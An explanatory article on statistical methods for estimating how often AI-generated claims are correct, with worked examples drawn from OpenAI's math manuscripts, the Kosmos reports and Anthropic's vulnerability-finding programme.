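OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. With 200 verdicts, the root-mean-square error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than using no strata and about as accurate as 75 verdicts drawn at random. GPT-5.5's confidence ratings were concentrated in a few bands, so equal allocation used most of the verdicts on bands that held few answers.

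Stratifying by stated confidence works even when the confidence is inaccurate, because confidence is used only to sort the answers into strata, which are then sampled at random. In a second test with images, average stated confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models, by 10.1 points for the best calibrated and by 59.6 for another. If a model gave 99% confidence for every answer, there would be only one stratum and no gain from stratifying, but the estimate would still be valid.

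Neyman allocation depends on S_j, which nobody knows before the review. Choi and colleagues computed their Neyman figure from the answer key, as a benchmark for what is achievable. A team without an answer key can estimate S_j from an earlier batch or a pilot. In Choi and colleagues' two-stage design, reviewers first check about ten claims in each stratum. They estimate its precision as (x + ½)/(m + 1), where x of the m pilot claims are correct, which keeps the estimated S_j above zero even if every pilot claim is correct. They then distribute the remaining reviews in proportion to the number of unreviewed claims times the estimated S_j.

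Simply pooling the two stages would bias the result. A pilot that happens to come out clean attracts few further reviews, so its good luck keeps a large weight, while a disappointing pilot attracts many reviews that dilute it. The unbiased estimate lets pilot claims represent only themselves:

p̂_j = [x + (N_j − m) × p̂₂]/N_j,

where p̂₂ is the share correct in the second stage. Suppose the 30 correct out of 50 in the low-confidence stratum had come from a pilot with 7 of 10 correct and a second stage with 23 of 40. The estimate would be (7 + 490 × 0.575)/500, or 57.8%, instead of 60%.

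### Bounds for strata with few errors

The normal approximation fails when samples are small and errors are rare. Stratifying makes each sample smaller, and good strata make errors rarer in some of them. A stratum with no errors in its sample would add nothing to the calculated variance. Even the four errors in the worked case are few for a stratum that makes up 70% of the batch, so the lower bound of 92.5% is somewhat less reliable than its confidence level implies.

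One remedy is to compute an exact Clopper–Pearson lower bound for each stratum and combine them. With three strata, each bound is allowed a third of the 5% error, which keeps the chance that any of them is too high to at most 5%. If 196 of 200, 135 of 150 and 30 of 50 sampled claims are correct, the bounds at 98.33% confidence are 94.7%, 83.5% and 44.0%, and their weighted average is 89.3%. This combined bound is conservative because it allows for bad luck in all three strata at once.

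Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any pattern of errors. It limits the probability that the estimate misses the true value by ε or more to

2 exp(−2ε²/Σ(w_j²/n_j)).

The sum in the exponent is smallest under proportional allocation, where it equals one divided by the total number of reviews. The observed failure rates in their simulations were all below the bounds, often far below. With 200 verdicts allocated proportionally, the formula gives an upper bound of 74% on the probability of missing by five points or more, while a typical error of 2.46 points implies a probability of about 4%. Keeping the error under five points with 95% confidence takes 738 verdicts by Hoeffding and about 190 by the normal approximation. For the 10,000 software reports, a one-sided version gives a lower bound of 87.5%, weaker than the combined exact bound.

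When every reviewed claim is correct, a sharper bound comes from finding the largest number of wrong claims the batch could hold while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean review. That number is largest when all the errors are in the stratum where each review represents the most claims. In the worked design, one review represents 35 high-confidence reports, about 17 medium-confidence ones or 10 low-confidence ones, so the worst case puts every error in the high-confidence stratum. A clean sample of 200 from that stratum is compatible with 1.5% of it being wrong, about 104 reports, which gives a lower bound of 99.0% for the batch. Under proportional allocation, each review represents 25 reports and the bound is 99.25%, the same as for a simple random sample. A team that expects few or no errors should therefore stay close to proportional allocation, even if a pilot suggests a different allocation.

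### OpenAI's mathematical results as strata

Some batches are already divided into groups when they are released. For example, some of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came with proofs that a computer had checked in Lean. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised more such proofs as they became available. According to the repository's description, "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release).

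Published figures for the share that has been checked range from 22% to around 45%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counts 162 manuscripts whose main result has been verified, or 22% of the 722. Both figures date from the first week, and they may describe nearly the same proofs, since 162 is 44% of the release's 372 families. A month later, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third of the results, and *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, put it at around 45% of the papers.

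The last figure includes every paper with any Lean code, which is too broad for a stratum that is supposed to be correct. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Papers like these belong with the unchecked papers.

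A complete Lean proof of the main theorem settles whether the argument is valid, so reviewers need not spend time on it. Take the 372 families as the units, with one main result each, and apply the 42%. That makes 156 results certified and 216 not. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that experts can review 60 results. They draw all 60 at random from the 216 and find 51 correct, or 85%. These review results are invented, since nobody has carried out such a review. The estimate is

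(156 + 216 × 0.85)/372 = 339.6/372 = 91.3%,

with a standard error of 2.3 points, all of it from the uncertified stratum. Only one stratum involves sampling, so the lower bound needs no splitting. The hypergeometric calculation gives at least 166 correct results among the 216, and so at least 322 of the 372, or 86.6%.

If the experts had drawn their sample of 60 from the whole release, about 25 reviews would have gone to proofs that a computer had already checked. The standard error would have been 3.4 points, and they would have needed more than 100 reviews to reduce it to 2.3. They could also divide the uncertified stratum by field. This helps statistically, and it also helps in practice because a specialist in combinatorics can rarely judge a paper in algebraic geometry.

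The certified stratum could still contain errors because its formal statements may not match the original problems. Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had confirmed the match, and Xena reported in November that the checks had still not been done systematically, though it saw no reason to expect failures. If eight of the 156 turned out to prove something else, the estimate would fall by about two points. Comparing statements is usually much quicker than checking proofs. The formal statement of the release's best-known result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses a standard library definition. Some comparisons can be laborious, though. In a separate project by the company Axiom, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. If mathematicians compared a random 48 of the 156 statements with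 the originals and found no mismatch, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 149 match.

### When one mistake sinks several claims

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error affected all three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew. It invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, so counting by manuscript turns one mistake by the model into three failed claims. None of the three manuscripts had a Lean proof.

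A *cluster* is a group of claims likely to be right or wrong together because they share a source, method or argument. OpenAI's families are one guide to the clusters in its release. They average about two manuscripts each, but their size varies by field. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 in 37 families for combinatorics. Clusters can also span families. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which has been confirmed yet. A team could find such links by listing which manuscripts cite one another.

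Clusters affect the bounds when the team samples whole clusters or wants to draw conclusions about future outputs, but not when it takes a simple random sample of single claims from a fixed batch. Sampling whole clusters often saves time, since an expert who has worked through a long paper can check its two sequels quickly.

The loss of information depends on the *intracluster correlation*, ρ, the correlation between the correctness of two claims from the same cluster. If every cluster holds m claims and each claim has variance σ² = p(1 − p), the number correct in a cluster has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The first term is what independent claims would give, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the whole by the first term gives the *design effect*,

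1 + (m − 1)ρ,

the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate. The *effective sample size* is the number of claims reviewed divided by this factor. Suppose experts review 400 claims in 100 clusters of four. If ρ = 0, the 400 claims are worth 400 independent ones. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and they are worth 160. If ρ = 1, each cluster stands or falls together and the 400 claims are worth 100. When clusters differ in size, the average size understates the effect, because large clusters contribute far more pairs.

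The *cluster bootstrap* puts bounds on precision without requiring an estimate of ρ. From the k reviewed clusters, a program draws k at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the verdicts in each. It computes the precision of this sample, then repeats the process several thousand times. The 5th percentile of the results is an approximate 95% lower bound, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a two-sided interval. In a stratified review, the program resamples clusters separately within each stratum and applies the weights each time.

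*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to evaluate AI systems that review scientific papers. It measures how often a system made more comments on the weaker of two papers. Thirty strong and thirty weak papers form 900 pairs, but each paper appears in 30 of them, so an oddity in one paper affects all 30. Resampling papers instead of pairs accounts for this. On a subset of 74 papers, the best system ranked 83% of pairs correctly, with an interval of 73% to 91%. With 900 independent pairs, the margin would have been about 2.5 points either way.

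Like the normal interval, the cluster bootstrap gives a lower bound of 100% when every reviewed claim is correct. It also needs a reasonable number of clusters, but many evaluations of AI-written research have very few.

### The Kosmos evaluation

Kosmos is an AI system that analyses datasets, searches the scientific literature and writes up its findings in long reports. *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (Mitchener et al., 2025) reports that expert evaluators judged 102 statements from three of these reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements about the literature, and 57.9% (11 of 19) for statements that synthesised or interpreted the findings.

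The breakdown by type is more useful than the total, because the total depends on the mix of types. If another report were 30% data analysis, 20% literature and 50% synthesis, the same rates would give a precision of 71%. The synthesis rate is the least certain because it is based on only 19 statements. Its Wilson interval is 36% to 77%, even if the statements are independent.

The 102 statements are probably not independent, since one mislabelled column in a dataset could make a dozen statements in the same report wrong. Treating all 102 as independent gives a Wilson interval of 71% to 86% for the overall figure. The statements come from three reports, an average of 34 each, so even a small correlation within reports would make the interval much wider.

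| Intracluster correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 102 | ±7.8 points |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 38 | ±12.8 points |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 24 | ±16.3 points |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 13 | ±21.6 points |

The values of ρ are assumptions, and three reports are too few to estimate it. Three reports are also too few to use the usual multiplier of 1.96, which requires a good estimate of the variation between clusters. For three clusters, the corresponding value from Student's t distribution is 4.30, which would widen the margin at ρ = 0.05 to 28 points.

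The bootstrap is unreliable with only three reports. Suppose each report had 34 statements, with 30, 28 and 23 accurate (an invented split that adds up to the right total). Each bootstrap sample draws three reports with replacement, so the worst report is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 samples, or 3.7% of the time. Since this is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the 95% interval is the precision of the worst report. The upper end is likewise the precision of the best, so the interval runs from 68% to 88%. The same would happen with any three reports of equal length. But an interval from the lowest to the highest precision of three random reports contains the precision of the median Kosmos report only 75% of the time.

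The 79.4% is therefore reasonable evidence about those three reports but weak evidence about Kosmos reports in general. Checking more statements from the same three reports would hardly improve the general estimate. Each report counts as at most 1/ρ independent statements, so at ρ = 0.1 the effective sample size could not exceed 30, however many statements the experts checked.

For the same effort, evaluators could learn more by checking fewer statements in more reports. If becoming familiar with a report costs a hours and checking one statement costs b hours, the most informative number of statements per report is

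m = √(a(1 − ρ)/(bρ)).

With four hours per report, one hour per statement and ρ = 0.1, this comes to six statements per report. Checking 34 statements in each of three reports would take 114 hours and provide about as much information as 24 independent statements, while checking six in each of eleven reports would take 110 hours and provide as much as 44. If the reports differ greatly in length, the evaluators should weight each report's result by the number of statements it contains, as with strata.

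## When the reviewed claims were not drawn at random

Experts usually review claims for some purpose other than estimating precision. A security team wants to fix dangerous flaws quickly, and a mathematician would rather read a proof that interests her than one picked at random. Their verdicts are still evidence about the batch, but the formulas for random samples don't apply, because nobody knows how likely each claim was to be reviewed.

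### How review becomes selective

The precision measured on the reviewed claims is too high when correct claims are more likely than wrong ones to be reviewed, and too low when they are less likely. How claims reach reviewers often suggests whether the estimate is too high or too low.

| What decides which claims get a review | Likely effect on the reviewed figure |
|---|---|
| Most promising claims first | Too high |
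| Most severe claims first | Too high for severity, uncertain for validity |
| Easiest claims first | Too high if confirming is quick, too low if refuting is quick |
| Reviewers choose their own topics | Uncertain, but too low if they pick claims they doubt |
| Complaints from users | Too low |
| Only finished reviews appear | Too high if the unfinished ones mostly concern wrong claims |

If reviewers start with the flaws that a model rated critical, they will probably confirm a larger share as serious than they would in the whole batch. But the share they find valid may be lower than in the whole batch, because severe claims are more ambitious and may be wrong more often.

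Reviewing the easiest claims first can also bias the precision estimate in either direction. An expert can confirm a software flaw in minutes if the report includes a working demonstration, but may need days to rule out a vague report. With long proofs, incorrect ones are often quicker to check, because a referee who finds a fatal error on page two can stop there, while a correct eighty-page proof takes weeks. Publishing only finished reviews has the same effect.

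Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) write in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that, for AI systems already in use, a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention often determines which conversations reach a human grader. Complaints give a minimum number of errors but little information about the remaining claims. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts, but this does not imply an error rate of 0.4%.

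### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three terms. For a batch of N claims with precision P, of which experts review n,

reviewed figure − P = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of correctness across the batch, √(P(1 − P)), with each correct claim scored 1 and each wrong one 0. The middle term depends only on the share of claims reviewed. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation across all N claims between being reviewed and being correct. It is zero on average when the reviewed claims are drawn at random, and positive when correct claims are more likely to be reviewed.

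To derive the identity, let G be 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, let R be 1 for a reviewed claim and 0 for the others, and let f be the review share n/N. The reviewed figure is the batch average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting P leaves Cov(R, G)/f, where Cov is the covariance across the batch. By the definition of correlation, Cov(R, G) = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the identity. It holds however the sample was chosen, as long as the verdicts are right.

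Suppose a batch of 10,000 claims has a precision of 90%, experts review 500 of them (5%), and ρ is 0.029. The error is

0.029 × √(9,500/500) × 0.3 = 0.029 × 4.36 × 0.3 = 0.038,

so the experts find 93.8% correct, 3.8 points too many. A correlation of 0.029 sounds negligible, but here it means that they reviewed 469 of the 9,000 correct claims (5.2%) and 31 of the 1,000 wrong ones (3.1%). Correct claims were about 1.7 times as likely to get a review. With these numbers ρ cannot exceed 0.076, the value at which all 500 reviewed claims would be correct.

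The usual 95% interval for 469 correct out of 500 is 91.7% to 95.9%, which misses the true precision. A larger review can make the interval more misleading. If the batch held 100,000 claims and experts reviewed 5,000 with the same correlation, the error would still be 3.8 points, but the margin would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.7, so the error would grow from 3.5 standard errors to 11. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) gives the general rule that, at a fixed review share and correlation, the error measured in standard errors grows with √n. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

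Meng also describes the loss of accuracy using an effective sample size, the number of random draws that would give the same mean squared error. It is about f/((1 − f)ρ²), which is 63 in both examples, so a random sample of 63 claims would be as accurate as either selective review. Meng's example is a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

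A team cannot determine ρ from the reviewed claims, because R equals 1 for all of them. It therefore cannot calculate the error and subtract it. Pollsters can calculate ρ after an election, when the votes are counted, but a team reviewing AI-generated claims has no equivalent count of which claims are correct.

Kawano and colleagues simulated this kind of selection in September 2026 with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model on a scale from 1 to 100. The full set of ratings let them compare each estimate with the true value. They drew samples in which responses the user had passed over were about twice as likely to appear as those the user had chosen. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, compared with 54.1 for the others, so the samples understated satisfaction. At a 5% sample, the correlation between a response's rating and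 its inclusion in the sample was 0.029 in magnitude. Over 100 repetitions, the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Adding an automated judge's scores did not fix the problem.

Checking more claims does not remove the bias, because it depends on relative rates of review. If correct claims are r times as likely as wrong ones to be reviewed, the ratio of correct to wrong claims in the sample is r times the ratio in the batch. In the example with 90% precision, the ratio is 9 to 1 in the batch and about 15 to 1 in the sample. Kawano and colleagues used an artificial selection rule, but they report that the resulting bias matches that of a typical online opt-in survey panel. Expert review of AI-generated claims could be more or less selective than that.

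### Anthropic's vulnerability programme

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). Applying these rates to all 6,202, Anthropic projected that "nearly 3,900" would prove to be flaws of high or critical severity.

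The projected total is 6,202 × 1,094/1,752 = 3,873 confirmed findings. If the 1,752 reviewed findings had been a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 3,750 to 3,990. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1,094, if reviewers confirmed none of the other 4,450 findings, to 5,544, if they confirmed all of them.

If c of the n reviewed claims in a batch of N are correct, the batch's precision lies between c/N and (c + N − n)/N. These *worst-case bounds* differ by the unreviewed share of the batch. Economists call them Manski bounds after Charles Manski, who proposed them in 1989. They hold for any pattern of selection, provided the reviewers' verdicts are correct.

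Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives later counts for candidates of every severity. The totals for 2 November are 37,966 candidates, 6,376 reviewed by the firms and 6,009 confirmed as valid.

| | May: confirmed as high or critical | November: valid at any severity |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in the batch | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Met the definition | 1,094 | 6,009 |
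| Reviewed figure | 62.4% | 94.2% |
| 95% interval if the draw had been random | 60.5% to 64.4% | 93.7% to 94.8% |
| Worst-case bounds | 17.6% to 89.4% | 15.8% to 99.0% |

The columns use different batches and definitions, so the difference between them is not a trend. The 15.8% figure is not a realistic estimate for November, since it would require all 31,590 unreviewed candidates to be false alarms. The worst-case bounds rely only on the verdicts, and any narrower range also requires an argument about the unreviewed findings.

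The draw was not random with respect to severity. Anthropic's dashboard describes a process that prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws, and the May counts show the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates by then, of which 1,726 were valid. Findings that the model rated high or critical made up about nine-tenths of the reviewed group but only 27% of all candidates. Echo, a software supply-chain company that compiled the counts, cautioned that the valid share may describe only the best candidates.

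The accuracy of the 3,900 projection depends on the order in which the firms reviewed the 6,202 findings, which Anthropic does not describe. If they reviewed critical findings before high-severity ones, the projection is probably too large, because a critical finding can drop one level and still count as high severity.

### What "valid" and "severe" include

A finding counts as valid if a security firm reproduces it and judges it to be a real bug. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and bugs that the software's maintainers decide not to fix. Some of these unfixed bugs lie outside a project's threat model or in code that attackers can rarely reach. Both rules are defensible, but they mean that the 6,009 valid findings represent fewer than 6,009 distinct flaws that someone should repair. In November Anthropic reduced three of its published totals,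 largely because many findings it had reported duplicated its other findings.

Anthropic notes that a firm may have wrongly marked a finding as valid or false. It describes the count of valid findings as only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to accumulate. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws by 2 November. Anthropic had also sent them 3,225 findings without outside review and warned that some might be false. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports in total, but this means only that they replied, so it cannot substitute for a verdict.

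A maintainer's verdict can differ sharply from the model's. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report on curl, a data-transfer tool, that listed five vulnerabilities the model had labeled "confirmed." After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one. The case shows why the model's confirmation should not count as a review. But five findings from one project cannot support a rate for thousands of others, and readers heard about these because a maintainer chose to write about them.

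*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, including help with deciding which to fix first, so it benefits if readers distrust the model's ratings. The sample is also selective, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and maintainers may be less likely to publish one for a minor flaw. If so, the gap across all findings would be wider.

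These percentages imply that maintainers agreed with between 47% and 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, depending on how many flaws they rated higher than Claude did. The security firms agreed with 69% of such ratings among the findings they judged valid in May (1,094 of 1,587). Applying the maintainers' range to the May batch, while keeping the firms' 90.6% for validity, would lower the projection from 3,900 to between 2,600 and 3,150. This assumes that the findings maintainers rated are typical of the rest, which is as doubtful as the assumption behind 3,900.

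Garrity also doubts the valid share, then 91.4%, because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weak because Anthropic withdraws an entry not only when it retracts a finding, but also when the finding duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry. Fixes also lag behind reports by weeks or months.

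### Weighting the verdicts

Several standard corrections use what a team knows about the unreviewed claims. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 software reports include a working demonstration of the flaw and 6,000 do not. Reviewers prefer reports with a demonstration. They check 400 of those and find 380 correct (95%), then check 100 of the others and find 70 correct (70%). Overall, 450 of the 500 reviewed reports are correct (90%).

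*Post-stratification* sorts the verdicts into groups after the review and weights each group's precision by the group's share of the batch. The formula is the same as for a stratified sample, but the reviewed claims were not drawn at random within each group. Suppose reviewers judged 95% of the claims they checked correct in a group that makes up 40% of the batch, and 70% correct in a group that makes up the other 60%. The estimate is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

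*Inverse-probability weighting* lets each reviewed claim stand for 1/π claims, where π is its chance of review:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ y_i/π_i,

with y_i equal to 1 if reviewed claim i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When a chance procedure has set every π, this is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is unbiased over repeated samples. Otherwise an analyst has to estimate π from recorded features of the claims, such as severity or programming language. In the example, π is 1/10 for reports with a demonstration and 1/60 for the others, so the estimate is (380 × 10 + 70 × 60)/10,000, again 80%.

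The *Begg–Greenes correction* comes from medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive scan than after a negative one. The resulting error is called *verification bias*. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyses two datasets in which doctors had verified 344 of 650 patients after a liver scan and only 88 of 900 after a breast scan. For each test result, the correction calculates what proportion of the verified patients have the disease and applies that proportion to the unverified patients. For the software reports, the demonstration corresponds to the test result and correctness to the disease. The correction estimates that 95% of 3,600 unreviewed reports and 70% of the other 5,900 are correct, a total of 7,550. Adding the 450 already confirmed gives 8,000, or 80% of the batch.

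Medical researchers mainly use the correction to estimate a test's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients who test positive. The equivalent here is the share of correct reports that include a demonstration. That share is 84% (380/450) among reviewed reports but 47.5% (3,800/8,000) in the whole batch. A team that relied on the 84% and discarded every report without a demonstration would lose more than half of the real flaws.

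All three methods give 80% because they all assume that, within each group, unreviewed claims are correct as often as reviewed ones. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that 80% is right. When this assumption holds, statisticians call the unobserved verdicts *missing at random*. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* states the medical version of the assumption, which is that among patients with the same test result and other recorded information, the decision to verify a patient's disease status must be unrelated to whether the patient has the disease. The methods also need some reviews in every group, since a group with none provides no verdicts to weight.

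Recording more features makes the assumption more plausible. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies Begg–Greenes to three screening tests at once, which corresponds to grouping reports by demonstration, severity and language together. But the assumption still fails if reviewers skim reports and skip those they find dubious, because that judgement uses information that no record contains. Simulations cannot show whether reviewers do this. Arifin and Yusof found that their new methods performed about as well as existing ones, but they simulated data in which the chance of verification depended only on the test result (80% after a positive one, 40% after a negative one), which made the assumption true by construction. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised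 experiment.

Anthropic's May figures allow a rough post-stratification by severity. Subtracting the high and critical findings from Help Net Security's totals leaves about 148 reviewed findings of medium or low severity, of which about 139, or 94%, were valid. This split is approximate because Anthropic had assessed a few of the severe findings itself. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all 23,019 candidates gives 0.27 × 90.6% + 0.73 × 94% = 93%, slightly above the reviewed figure of 90.8%. This suggests that prioritizing severe findings did not inflate the valid share. But the 94% comes from reviews of fewer than 1% of the medium and low findings, and nobody has published how the firms came to review them.

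### How much selection a conclusion can survive

A *sensitivity analysis* replaces the assumption that reviewed and unreviewed findings are alike with a limit on how much they differ, then varies that limit. For the May batch, the total number of findings that reviewers would confirm as high or critical is 1,094 + 4,450q, where q is the share of the 4,450 unassessed findings that they would confirm as such.

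| Share of the unassessed findings confirmed | Total confirmed | Share of all 6,202 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,094 | 17.6% |
| 30% | 2,429 | 39.2% |
| 50% | 3,319 | 53.5% |
| 62.4% (same as the assessed findings) | 3,873 | 62.4% |
| 80% | 4,654 | 75.0% |
| 100% | 5,544 | 89.4% |

Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, assume that the averages of the observed and unobserved values differ by at most K. With K = 10 percentage points, q lies between 52.4% and 72.4%, and the total between about 3,430 and 4,320. They also report a *breakdown point*, which in terms of K is the largest difference at which a conclusion still holds. The conclusion that there are at least 3,000 severe flaws holds as long as q is at least 42.8%, so its breakdown point is 19.6 points. For at least 3,500 severe flaws, the breakdown point is 8.4 points.

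If the 1,752 findings had been a random sample, the assessed and unassessed groups would have differed by less than about 2.7 points in 95% of draws. Multiplying 2.7 points by 4,450 gives the margin of 120 around Anthropic's projection. Without a random draw, the limit on that difference has to come from knowledge of how the firms chose their work, and a limit of 2.7 points would be hard to justify.

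Another approach limits the chances of review. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, build on a method by Aronow and Lee in which each unit's chance of selection is unknown but lies between two fixed values. For yes-or-no verdicts the calculation is simple. If reviewers found c claims correct and w wrong, and correct claims were r times as likely as wrong ones to get a review, the precision of the batch is

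c/(c + rw).

In the November figures, c is 6,009 and w is 367. If valid findings were twice as likely as false ones to be reviewed, the batch's precision would be 89%. If they were five times as likely, it would be 77%, and at ten times, 62%. If false findings were twice as likely to be reviewed, it would be 97%. Precision therefore stays around 90% under moderate selection, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 94.2%.

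Other facts about the batch can rule out some values. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) narrows such ranges by requiring any assumed selection pattern to reproduce known averages for the whole population. Anthropic has Claude's severity rating for every candidate, so it could exclude selection patterns that imply a different mix of ratings from the batch's actual mix.

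A sensitivity analysis with no limit on the difference returns the worst-case bounds, which some statisticians consider too wide to be worth reporting. *Coping with Inductive Risk* recounts that William Cochran suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 but later judged its results too large to be useful. In response, the paper argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and that people who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the bounds. For Anthropic's programme, the worst-case range of 1,094 to 5,544 is little help in planning how many patches to expect, but it shows how much of the figure of 3,900 comes from an assumption. A useful report would give both the worst-case bounds and the narrower range for a stated value of K or r, with a reason for choosing that value.

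### A random follow-up sample

The strongest remedy is to draw a random sample from the claims that nobody has reviewed. The earlier verdicts then count only for the claims they concern, so it no longer matters how anyone chose those claims. If q̂ is the share of the follow-up sample that reviewers confirm, the estimated total is

c + (N − n) × q̂.

Suppose the security firms had drawn 150 of the 4,450 unassessed findings at random in May and confirmed 90 of them, or 60%, as high or critical. (These results are invented.) The estimate would be 1,094 + 4,450 × 0.60 = 3,764. Only the second term involves sampling, so the 95% margin is

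1.96 × 4,450 × √(0.6 × 0.4/150) = 349,

and the total is about 3,760 ± 350. With 9% more reviewing, the range narrows from 4,450 findings to 700. For a claim of "at least", the exact one-sided bound on q is about 53%, which gives at least 3,450 severe flaws.

If the firms had confirmed only 60 of the 150, the estimate would be about 2,870, and the original projection would have been a thousand too high. In either case, the follow-up gives a usable total, and no one needs to work out why the first group was different.

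The follow-up is less precise than a random sample from the start would have been. It takes about 1,000 follow-up reviews to reach the margin of 120 that 1,752 random reviews would have given. These extra reviews are needed because the first group was chosen by other criteria, though the security benefit of finding severe flaws early may well have justified that choice.

Reviewing a random 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates in the November batch would add about 6% to the reviewing already done. If 90% of them proved valid, the estimated precision for the whole batch would be 90.7%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The worst-case bounds are 83 points apart.

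One objection to random follow-up is that expert time is scarce. Anthropic describes human triage as the step that limits its programme, and an expert who spends a day on a randomly chosen minor finding cannot spend it on a critical one. A team can reduce this problem by giving severe findings a higher chance of selection and weighting the verdicts to correct for the unequal chances, as long as every unreviewed finding keeps a known, non-zero chance.

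Reviewers also have to reach a verdict on every finding in the follow-up. Each of the 150 findings represents about 30 others, so if 20 had no verdict and the team made no assumption about them, the range would widen by nearly 600. Replacing them with easier findings would bring back the original bias. The follow-up will probably include more of the difficult cases that reviewers had put off, so the team should allow more time per finding than in the first review.

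## Reviewers' mistakes and disagreements

Even a random sample with a verdict on every claim measures only the share of claims that reviewers accept. That share equals the precision of the batch if reviewers make no mistakes, or if their mistakes happen to cancel out. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong claims that a reviewer passes as correct. The *false rejection rate*, r, is the share of correct claims that a reviewer marks as wrong. In a batch with precision p, reviewers accept a share 1 − r of the correct claims and a share f of the wrong ones, so the total share accepted is

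a = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

Solving for p gives

p = (a − f)/(1 − r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose experts accept 376 of 400 randomly chosen software reports, or 94%. If they pass half of all wrong reports and never reject a correct one, then f = 0.5, r = 0 and

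p = (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 88%.

The experts caught 24 wrong reports. If they missed half of the wrong reports (f = 0.5), there were about 24 more that they didn't catch. Counting those raises the estimated number of wrong reports in the batch of 10,000 from 600 to 1,200.

The next table gives the corrected precision when reviewers accept 94% of claims.

| False acceptance rate | r = 0 | r = 2% | r = 5% |
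|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 97.8% |
| 75% | 76.0% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

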